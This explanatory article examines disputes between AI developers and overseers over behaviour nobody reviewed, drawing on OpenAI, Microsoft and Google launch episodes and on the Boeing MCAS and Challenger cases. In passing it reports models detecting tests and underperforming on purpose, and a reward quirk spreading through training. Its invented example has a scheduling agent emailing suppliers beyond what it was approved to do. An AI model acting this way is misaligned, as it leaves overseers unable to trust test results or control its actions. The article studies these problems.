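# Disagreements between AI designers and overseers over unreviewed behaviour

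## Who builds, who oversees, and what is unreviewed behaviour?

A designer is the person or team that builds or trains an AI system, and an overseer is anyone responsible for judging whether that system may run or keep running. They often disagree about unreviewed behaviour, which is anything the system does, or can do, that the people who had to approve its use never examined. The designer usually answers questions about such behaviour with an assurance, a statement that the system behaves acceptably or will do so. The overseer replies that nobody has shown this yet. Engineers had the same dispute over rockets and reactors long before AI, but AI systems have produced many new cases of it.

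A model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. Nearly all current models learn how to do this from data. A model is usually part of a larger system. In an example from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. An agent is a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code or sending mail. Reinforcement learning is training in which the developer rewards a model for certain outcomes, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward.

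An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run before or during its use. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published with the model. A safety case is more demanding than either because it must be a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

### Two roles that move

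The same people can be overseers in one dispute and designers in the next. OpenAI (2025), describing its own arrangements around the time of the Paris AI summit, listed a preparedness team that forecasts and measures dangerous capabilities, research teams that work on safety and alignment, and platform safety teams that watch how models behave once customers are using them. To the engineers who train a model, all of these people are overseers. Above them is the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that recommends safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rulebook for severe risks. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

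To a hospital that buys the finished product, the trainers, the safety teams and the leadership are one designer giving one assurance. A safety engineer who spent the spring arguing with the training team is by autumn one of the people whose work the hospital has to judge. A regulator sees the company in much the same way. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and it gave that explanation as a whole company. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company, also deal with it as one designer. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported their arrival in November.

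The hospital can also go from overseer to designer. Bengio and colleagues count any organisation that "designs, builds, or adapts" a model or system as a developer. Once the hospital's own IT department connects the model to patient records, it has designed part of the system, and the hospital's clinical safety officer becomes its overseer. In any dispute, it therefore helps to establish who is vouching for which part of the system, and to whom.

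Designers and overseers rarely start with the same information. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests, and much of this never leaves the company. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, such as when it protects intellectual property or keeps a model secure. But outside overseers still have to judge the designer's assurances without most of the evidence behind them.

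### What a review covers

When a reviewer approves a system, the approval covers only a particular version, for a permitted use under particular conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, quotes a standard definition from safety engineering that requires the case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". If the same software is used for another application, the old argument may no longer hold, even if the code hasn't changed.

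Access matters in the same way, since a model with a company mailbox poses different risks from the same model when it can only answer questions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) therefore ties the protections a model needs to its capabilities and its access. Rules about review are also limited in scope. The guidelines for safer training that OpenAI issued in September 2026 cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A team could follow them fully without examining how customers will use the model.

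An invented example shows where reviewed behaviour ends. A building-supplies firm buys a scheduling agent from a software company. In March the firm's operations manager tries it for two weeks and approves that version for arranging internal meetings on the calendars of forty office staff. In June the agent starts emailing suppliers to ask them to move deliveries that clash with staff meetings. The emails are polite, and most suppliers agree.

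Nobody at the firm approved this. There are four ways it could have come about.

**The firm skipped the review.** Perhaps the manager tested whether the agent booked meetings well without asking what else it could do with a mailbox. Buyers often have little safety information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four, and no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries it tried to fill. The survey measures what companies disclose, so some may have tested thoroughly without publishing the results, though unpublished results would help buyers little.

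**The system changed after the review.** Perhaps the software company replaced the underlying model in May. Developers routinely update systems after release. Bengio and colleagues describe developers fine-tuning released models further and connecting them to new databases. Nearly all the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a change by one developer can alter products at many firms whose reviewers examined the earlier version.

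The March trial used office calendars, which had no deliveries in them, so nobody tested that condition. The research literature describes many similar gaps. Bengio and colleagues cite some safeguards that fail when someone writes in a language uncommon in the training data, and others that fail when someone phrases a harmful request in the past tense. They also cite a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. The warm models' benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a reviewer who saw only those scores would have had no reason to object.

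When a behaviour first appears in use, the reviewer may have done everything one could reasonably ask. Suppose a model does something odd in one reply out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of missing it, yet a service that gives a million replies a day will produce it about a hundred times daily. Bengio and colleagues report a real example from medicine, a study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

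These descriptions overlap. For example, a model update can bring out a behaviour that appears only in conditions nobody tested. They are still worth separating because the remedies differ. A firm that skipped its review can still do it, while a firm whose supplier changed the model needs to be told about changes. More testing before release may help with untested conditions, but it helps much less with a behaviour so rare that it appears only under heavy use. To catch that behaviour, the overseer depends on someone watching the system after release.

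### Why learned systems produce so much of it

In conventional software, a programmer who wants a program to email suppliers writes an instruction to do so, and a reviewer can find it. Conventional programs also surprise their makers, but someone can usually trace the surprise to a line of code. A learned model's behaviour depends instead on numerical weights, billions of them or more, which the training procedure adjusts bit by bit as the model makes mistakes. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. No one can therefore yet rely on reading a model instead of testing it.

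The training target also causes surprises, because it captures only part of what the designer wants. A developer may train a model to predict the next word in a text when the real aim is a helpful and accurate product. In the invented example, suppose the software company used reinforcement learning and rewarded the agent for calendars without clashes. Moving a delivery to remove a clash would earn the same reward as moving a meeting, so training would give the agent no reason to leave suppliers' deliveries alone.

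A real case follows the same pattern. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models put goblins, gremlins and similar creatures into their answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward meant to pick out good answers happened to favour creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly eighty times as many per response as everything else. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to the other modes.

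OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the "Nerdy" personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did, even though it never launched with that personality. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Goblins are easy to spot and do little harm, but a less visible habit could have passed from one version to the next in the same way.

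There is also evidence that training can change behaviour it did not target. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, described findings that training a model on a single kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in general. Researchers induce such effects on purpose, so these findings do not establish how often they arise in commercial training. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that several experimental results may not carry over to real deployments.

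Parts of the system can still be reviewed. The software around a model is ordinary code, including the permission that lets the scheduling agent send mail outside the firm. A reviewer could have read that permission in March and removed it. The designer can fairly say that such controls make it unnecessary to predict everything the model might do. The overseer answers that somebody first has to think of checking the permission, and that the agent needs some permissions to be useful.

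### Facts, standards and authority

By July the building-supplies firm and the software company are arguing, and they are arguing about several things at once.

Part of the argument is about what the agent actually does. The software company says that it writes to suppliers only when a delivery clashes with a meeting, but the firm's head of IT has found two emails that match no clash. The two sides can settle much of this by checking logs or rerunning the agent on the same calendars. Questions about what the agent *could* do are harder. It has never agreed to a new price in an email, but nobody knows whether it would if a supplier proposed one. Even a direct test may mislead with the most capable models, because Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, and that some have performed below their abilities in experiments.

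Even if the two sides agree on every fact, including that the agent's sixty emails were all accurate and saved the office a good deal of telephoning, they can still disagree about standards. The software company thinks a scheduling agent is there to clear clashes. The head of IT holds that an email from the firm's address can commit the firm, and that being polite does not make it authorised. This disagreement rests on the burden of proof, that is, whether the software company must show that the emails are safe or the firm must show that they do harm. When there is little evidence, that choice can decide the case by itself.

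OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August 2026 for alerts about its own models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the designer, who loses time whenever an alert turns out to be false. If overseers had to confirm the violation first, the same half hour of inconclusive evidence would leave the model running, and a real problem would continue while people looked for proof. It is also unsettled how much risk is acceptable in the first place. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking the risks that developers decide to accept before a release.

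The remaining disagreement is over who decides. At the building-supplies firm, the operations manager wants to keep the emails and the head of IT wants them stopped. The software company can switch the feature off remotely, but the contract does not specify who may tell it to. Neither better logs nor an agreed definition of harm would help here. Large developers face the same question with far more at stake. The Future of Life Institute, an outside campaigning and research body, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index urges OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. A person could support or oppose this change regardless of whether they think the group's recommendations are correct.

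People often argue about one of these when they actually disagree about another. Suppose the head of IT objects to an agent writing in the firm's name without anyone's permission, and the software company responds by offering a thousand more test runs. No number of runs would resolve that objection, so the head of IT turns them down, which looks unreasonable to anyone who has misunderstood it. If the firm then blocks outside mail, the emails stop, but the firm still has no agreed answer on whether they were acceptable or who may allow them again.

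## How does a system come to run with unreviewed behaviour?

The building-supplies firm had no formal process for reviewing its scheduling agent, and the agent unsurprisingly did things nobody had considered. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Boeing all had formal processes, with written rules and staff to apply them, but each still put a system into use, or nearly did, without the review that somebody thought it needed.

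### GPT-4 in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) described them in a paper for the UK government. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which would include its use in a product such as Bing. Staff prepared documents for the board on the model's risks and what they had done about them. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product.

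Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said that this process had failed in 2022. In a New York Times report, he said Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then unreleased GPT-4. People had told him that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

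Kokotajlo was partly passing on what colleagues had told him. Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI readiness team, testified in court in May 2026 as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

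People who want to launch a product usually believe it is safe, so a rule that requires review only when they think it is unsafe will almost never apply. If a company skips the review for a weak model, its staff also get no practice at delaying a launch before a dangerous model comes along.

A reasonable reply is that if everyone agreed the risk was small, a review would probably have taken time and changed nothing. A trial in one country can also turn up problems that no test before release would find, which is why Microsoft's paper lists gradual release among the safety measures for Bing Chat.

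A trial only helps if someone acts on the results. On 23 November 2022, a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled those that reporters and others got from the new Bing in February 2023. If they were genuine, the problem had appeared in the trial about three months earlier, and Microsoft launched with it anyway.

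Microsoft has given more than one account of its tests in India. In early 2023 it told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" there since late 2020. In 2024 its spokesperson Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed the GPT-4 test after The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. This account of the reversal is second-hand, but it agrees with Campbell's testimony, and Shaw's denial now looks weak.

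OpenAI's directors, who are separate from the safety board, heard about the test by accident. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes the New Yorker's account, in which an employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the episode "just was kind of completely ignored".

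### An exemption that the lawyers had not given

Musk's trial also brought out a case in which the review took place only because Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, checked what she had heard. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her video deposition. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No".

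Murati went to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel, and found that what he said and what Altman said "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the court a harsher version. Piedmont Exedra reports that he contended Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. If this is the same model, the first half of his claim conflicts with the testimony of Murati, who sent the model to the board. Molo put his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying as an expert witness. Schizer, who had to assume that Molo's facts were true, said a board of directors could not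 accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, which is close to Campbell's point about India.

Altman replied in general terms in court. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he said "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Neither outlet reports that he gave a specific answer about the legal department.

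Altman may have misunderstood the legal advice or remembered it wrongly. Murati's check showed only that his version differed from Kwon's, not what he believed when he spoke to her. She now runs a rival company, which gives Altman's defenders a reason to discount her account, but she also criticised the directors for firing him in 2023, so she has not consistently opposed him.

Something similar had happened in the winter of 2022. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, says Altman told the directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

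In both episodes Altman vouched for the state of a review, which is much easier to check than a model's behaviour. Murati found the discrepancy by talking to Kwon, without needing evaluations or technical staff. The directors could have asked the committee what it had approved.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI reviewed GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, but it fitted the tests into one week. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its new *Preparedness Framework*. That July, a Washington Post report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, cited three people familiar with the matter who said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

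Employees expected the model to pass, but they complained at the time, dismayed that the company was treating its own safety procedure as an afterthought. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful for staff. She added that OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them.

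A member of the preparedness team gave the Post a fuller defence. In April he had gone to company leaders, including Murati, and they had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs in the weeks before, and lined up human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it".

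The two sides agree about the week but disagree about whether it was enough. The best part of OpenAI's case is its fallback plan, since it had a tested alternative ready. A company with nothing else to launch must respond to a bad test result by either ignoring it or cancelling in public, and people under that pressure tend to find reasons to ignore it.

The plan still depended on the tests showing a problem clearly and on someone having time to notice. A week is enough to run a list of planned tests, but it leaves very little time to design, run and interpret a better one if a result is ambiguous or surprising. Unreviewed behaviour usually first appears as a surprise. OpenAI seems to have accepted some of this, since Held said the company would allow more time in future.

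### Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" release

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card (OpenAI calls this a system card). Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe the promises that this appeared to break. Google had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report with every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. It made similar commitments under a G7 code later that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google also advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet, so it could hardly argue that the release was minor.

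Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, gave the company's explanation in early April. She said Google considered the model an "experimental" release, meant to gather feedback before a production launch, and would publish the card once the model became generally available. She also said Google had already done safety testing. A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson first said this on 2 April. Google had still not published a card a week later, but did so in the middle of the month.

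This failure was different from the one in India. Google says that its own staff examined the model, and nothing suggests otherwise. Nobody outside the company had the power to approve or block it, because the pledges covered only publication. But Google delayed outsiders' chance to judge its assurance while the public was already using the model. It also did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

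Companies have good reasons to release experimental versions. Users find faults that testers miss, and the "experimental" label warns users to expect some. But the label describes the company's plans for the product, while the risk depends on what the model can do and how many people can use it. Neither changes when the company later drops the label. If the designer alone decides what counts as experimental, it also decides when its promise of a safety report takes effect. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements that companies cannot avoid.

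Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made a comparison with transport, saying that nobody would suggest bringing a car or a plane to market quickly and looking into its safety later. The recent history of aviation is less reassuring than her comparison suggests.

### How MCAS grew after Boeing had assessed it

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. Two public inquiries examined how the software had passed certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019. The Democratic majority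 staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published a final report in September 2020.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. When the aircraft flew with its nose pitched steeply up, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the nose rise more easily than the certification rules allowed. MCAS counteracted this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare manoeuvre, a sharp turn at high speed. Test flights then showed a similar handling problem at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing extended the software to deal with that too.

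| | First design | After the 2016 change |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acted | Sharp turns at high speed | Also at low speed, close to a stall |
| What set it off | A steep angle to the oncoming air, together with high g-force | A steep angle to the oncoming air alone |
| Furthest it moved the stabiliser in one activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Each step had an engineering reason. Air flows more slowly over the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to turn further to have the same effect, and Boeing raised the limit to more than four times its old value. An aircraft approaching a stall in slow, level flight does not experience high g-force, so Boeing had to drop the g-force condition. But that condition had also protected against false alarms, and without it a single faulty sensor measuring the aircraft's angle to the air could activate MCAS in ordinary flight.

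MCAS could also act repeatedly. If a pilot corrected the stabiliser with the switches on the control column, the software reset itself and acted again five seconds later if the sensor still gave a high reading. The stabiliser could travel just under 5 degrees nose-down, so two activations that the pilot did not undo could use up nearly all of that range.

The safety assessment Boeing gave the FAA used 0.6 degrees. Boeing's engineers judged that the low-speed version was no more hazardous than the original, and the company did not send the regulator a new assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification documents to reflect the changes and had never presented MCAS in them as one complete function. Some FAA staff knew about parts of MCAS, but separate groups had received the information in fragments, and the panel thought this made it hard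 for anyone to see what the whole system could do. It believed that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded closer scrutiny.

Pilots learned even less about MCAS. According to meeting minutes cited in the House report, Boeing staff worried in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. In March 2016, the month of the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, on the grounds that it operated only far outside normal flight. That was a fair description of the first design but not of the new one. The FAA agreed, and most airline pilots first heard of MCAS after the crash off Indonesia.

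In December 2015 a Boeing engineer wrote to colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing executives later told Congress that the design had met the certification standards on this point. Their claim relied on the company's assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement within about four seconds and follow a checklist they already knew. The same assumption made it seem unnecessary to tell pilots about MCAS by name. But according to the House report, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had called the result catastrophic. The committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

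Boeing defended itself after the crashes by saying that the FAA had considered the final configuration of MCAS and found that it met every requirement. The FAA did certify the aircraft, but Boeing's claim is hard to reconcile with the panel's finding that the written assessment described a weaker system than the one that flew. In October 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that the company had made mistakes.

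### The version of o1 that OpenAI tested

AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, sometimes between the safety tests and the launch. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on 5 December 2024, critics said that the company had tested a different version for safety. They were partly right. OpenAI's system card for o1 lists a near-final version and the released one. The company ran its standard checks for harmful content on the released version, but it ran the *Preparedness Framework* tests for severe risks on the near-final one, which outside testers also examined.

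In the same document, OpenAI said that between the two versions it had trained the model further to follow instructions and formatting requests better, without changing the base model. It had concluded that the earlier results still applied. A former member of its technical staff told the Financial Times in April 2025 that it was bad practice to release a different model from the one the company had evaluated. OpenAI answered that the versions it tested were basically identical to those it launched.

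That may well have been true of o1, and nobody has traced any harm to the difference. OpenAI also disclosed the mismatch, which Boeing did not do with its 2.5 degrees. But the conclusion depends on the designer's own judgement that a change was too small to matter, and Boeing's engineers made the same judgement about MCAS at low speed. This is harder to judge for a learned model, because extra training can have side effects that benchmarks miss, as happened with the models that researchers trained to sound warm. Better instruction-following could plausibly matter in the tests that OpenAI did not repeat, because a model that follows instructions more reliably may also follow harmful ones more reliably. OpenAI could have settled the question by repeating those tests on the version it released.

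## Why do designers and overseers judge the same behaviour differently?

People can reach opposite conclusions about a system without anyone lying or being careless, because they learned about it in different ways and stand to lose different things if they are wrong. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, explains the first cause in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) by distinguishing between the designer's model of a system, the operator's model, and the system as it actually runs.

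Designers form their model of the system before it is built, so the model describes an ideal or average system. A designer may assume that a valve closes in its average time, while real valves close faster or slower. The system differs from the design as soon as it is built, and it keeps changing in use. Operators get their model partly from training, which the designer's model shaped, and partly from running the system. Manuals always lag behind the changes, so operators keep testing their model against what happens. Leveson argues that they sometimes have to cross the limit of safe operation to find it.

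She gives an example from the US Air Force. A system had a relief valve and a backup in case the first one failed to open. The operator sent the command to open the first valve, and its indicator lights came on. But the designers had wired the lights to show only that power was reaching the valve, and the valve was still shut. The operator didn't open the backup, and the system exploded. Analysts had correctly judged it unlikely that both valves would fail together, but they hadn't considered a mistake in the wiring.

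Before the explosion, the designer could truthfully have said that the lights worked as designed. Software that causes an accident has often worked as designed too. Leveson writes that nearly all the serious accidents involving software in the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. When NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, the requirements did not state that the sensors on its legs could give false signals, or require the software to ignore those sensors until the craft was within forty metres of the ground. So when an overseer asks whether a system is safe, a designer can correctly answer that it is working as intended without establishing that it is safe.

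An operator handles the system every day, but a director or regulator may know it only through the designer's documents, as the FAA's specialists did with MCAS. A customer who watches a learned model all day may know some of its behaviour better than the people who trained it.

Information also gets lost inside a single organisation. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way specialisation, hierarchy and distance keep information from people even when nobody is concealing it. Her paper *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) describes how NASA reviewed the space shuttle, which had 60 million parts. Reviewers had far too much paperwork to read, so they relied on briefings from the engineers responsible for each part. They aggressively challenged what the engineers presented, but had little chance of noticing what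 was missing.

Deadlines and rewards affect judgement too. Leveson draws on Jens Rasmussen, who held that most decisions are sound by local standards, given the time, the budget and the short-term incentives. Each decision can look safe to the person making it and still be dangerous in combination with decisions made elsewhere. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising Congress that carrying commercial satellites would largely pay for it, so delays cost money. Vaughan thinks this pressure affected engineers as well as managers, and shaped what seemed reasonable to them before they consciously weighed anything.

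### Who pays for each mistake

Someone deciding whether to stop a system can raise a false alarm and stop one that would have been fine, or miss a hazard and leave a dangerous one running. These mistakes usually cause different harms, often to different people.

Suppose the software company and the building-supplies firm have read the same logs and agree that there is a 2% chance that the scheduling agent's emails to suppliers will commit the firm to a disastrous order within the next year. Switching off the emails for the year would cost the software company £10,000 in fees, while a disastrous order would cost it £100,000 in compensation. The firm would spend £1,000 of staff time phoning suppliers if the emails were switched off, while a disastrous order would cost it £500,000 beyond what the software company paid in compensation.

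| | Cost of switching off | Cost of a bad order | Expected loss at 2% | Switching off is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | £10,000 | £100,000 | £2,000 | 10% |
| Building-supplies firm | £1,000 | £500,000 | £10,000 | 0.2% |
| Both together | £11,000 | £600,000 | £12,000 | 1.8% |

The expected loss is the chance of a bad order multiplied by its cost. Stopping the emails would cost the software company £10,000 and save it an expected loss of £2,000, so it wants to keep them. The firm would give up only £1,000 to avoid an expected loss of £10,000, so it wants them stopped. Neither has made an error, and they will disagree whenever the chance is between 0.2% and 10%. If more testing cut the estimate from 2% to 1%, neither would change its mind, although keeping the emails would now cost the two of them less in total than stopping them.

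A contract can change who bears these costs. If the software company had to cover the whole £600,000, its expected loss would rise to £12,000 and it would want to switch the emails off. The firm would then bear none of the loss and would prefer to keep them on.

Real disputes are more complicated, because people seldom agree on the probability and some harms can't sensibly be valued in money. The people who would suffer most may also have no part in the decision. But the arithmetic is no reason to assume that the more cautious side is right. A designer who loses little from accidents will tend to run too many dangerous systems, but an overseer who loses nothing from delays will also tend to stop too many safe ones.

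### How damage to the shuttle became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The contractor Morton Thiokol designed the booster motors in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama oversaw the work.

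Thiokol and Marshall had been arguing about the joint since the 1970s. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of Marshall, describes a September 1977 test in which engineers filled a motor case with fluid at one and a half times ignition pressure. They expected the pressure to tighten the joint, but the joint bent open and both rings leaked.

Thiokol's report called the test "a complete success". The rings had leaked only towards the end of 20 cycles of pressure and release, which the company's engineers thought had damaged the rubber. Some of Marshall's engineers thought the leak showed a flawed design. Two of them, Leon Ray and John Miller, warned in January 1978 that the joint could leak hot gas with catastrophic results, and asked for a redesign. Their managers sided with Thiokol, mainly because the joints had not leaked when the company fired whole motors on the ground.

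Vaughan spent years reconstructing what happened next. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that she had expected a typical case of misconduct, in which managers knowingly took a reckless gamble. She changed her mind after reading the documents in the National Archives. She concluded that engineers and managers had together come to accept damage that their own design did not allow for, a process she named the "normalisation of deviance".

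The engineers assessed the damage one flight at a time. When a booster came back with a damaged ring, they treated the damage as an increased risk, looked for a cause, usually found one that seemed peculiar to that flight, and fixed it. They also calculated how much damage the joint could withstand. If the new damage fell within that margin, they classed it as an acceptable risk and made it part of the standard for judging the next case. Most boosters came back without such damage, so the bad flights looked random. Vaughan thinks the engineers would have seen a much clearer warning if the damage had appeared all at once or on every flight.

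The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that in 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, formally restricted launches after a backup ring was damaged, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The shuttle programme's senior managers did not know about the restriction or the waivers. One of them, Arnold Aldrich, discovered after the accident that the booster project had not been logging damage to the rings as an anomaly.

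### The night before the launch

On 27 January the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers were alarmed and put their case to NASA in a teleconference that evening.

The coldest launch until then had been in January 1985, when Thiokol estimated that the rings were at 53°F (12°C). On that flight, gas got past the main ring in both boosters and turned the grease behind it jet black. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that cold rubber hardens, so sealing the joint would be like pushing a brick into a crack rather than pushing in a sponge. The main ring had to seal within a fraction of a second of ignition. If it moved too slowly, the joint might open so far that the backup ring could not seal either.

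Boisjoly's evidence had gaps. Gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F (24°C), though he had inspected the hardware from both flights and thought the cold flight was much worse. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold rubber springs back.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not weaken the existing case for flying. In two laboratory tests at 30°F, a ring had sealed in time, though the tests did not use a real joint. He also objected to creating a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

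Some of this was reasonable, because 53°F was only the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had launched, and nobody had shown that the joint became unsafe just below it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the commission that he could see why NASA questioned 53°F. But he could not understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, which he believed was the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. He told the NASA managers that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

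Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, then asked for five minutes to talk with his colleagues in private, and they took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting with sketches and photographs until they felt nobody was listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth vice president, Cal Wiggins, then reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers.

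Kilminster went back on the line and read out the case for launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Vaughan points out that the line to Utah had been on mute, so the people at the other two sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that people at those sites had expected the launch to be called off.

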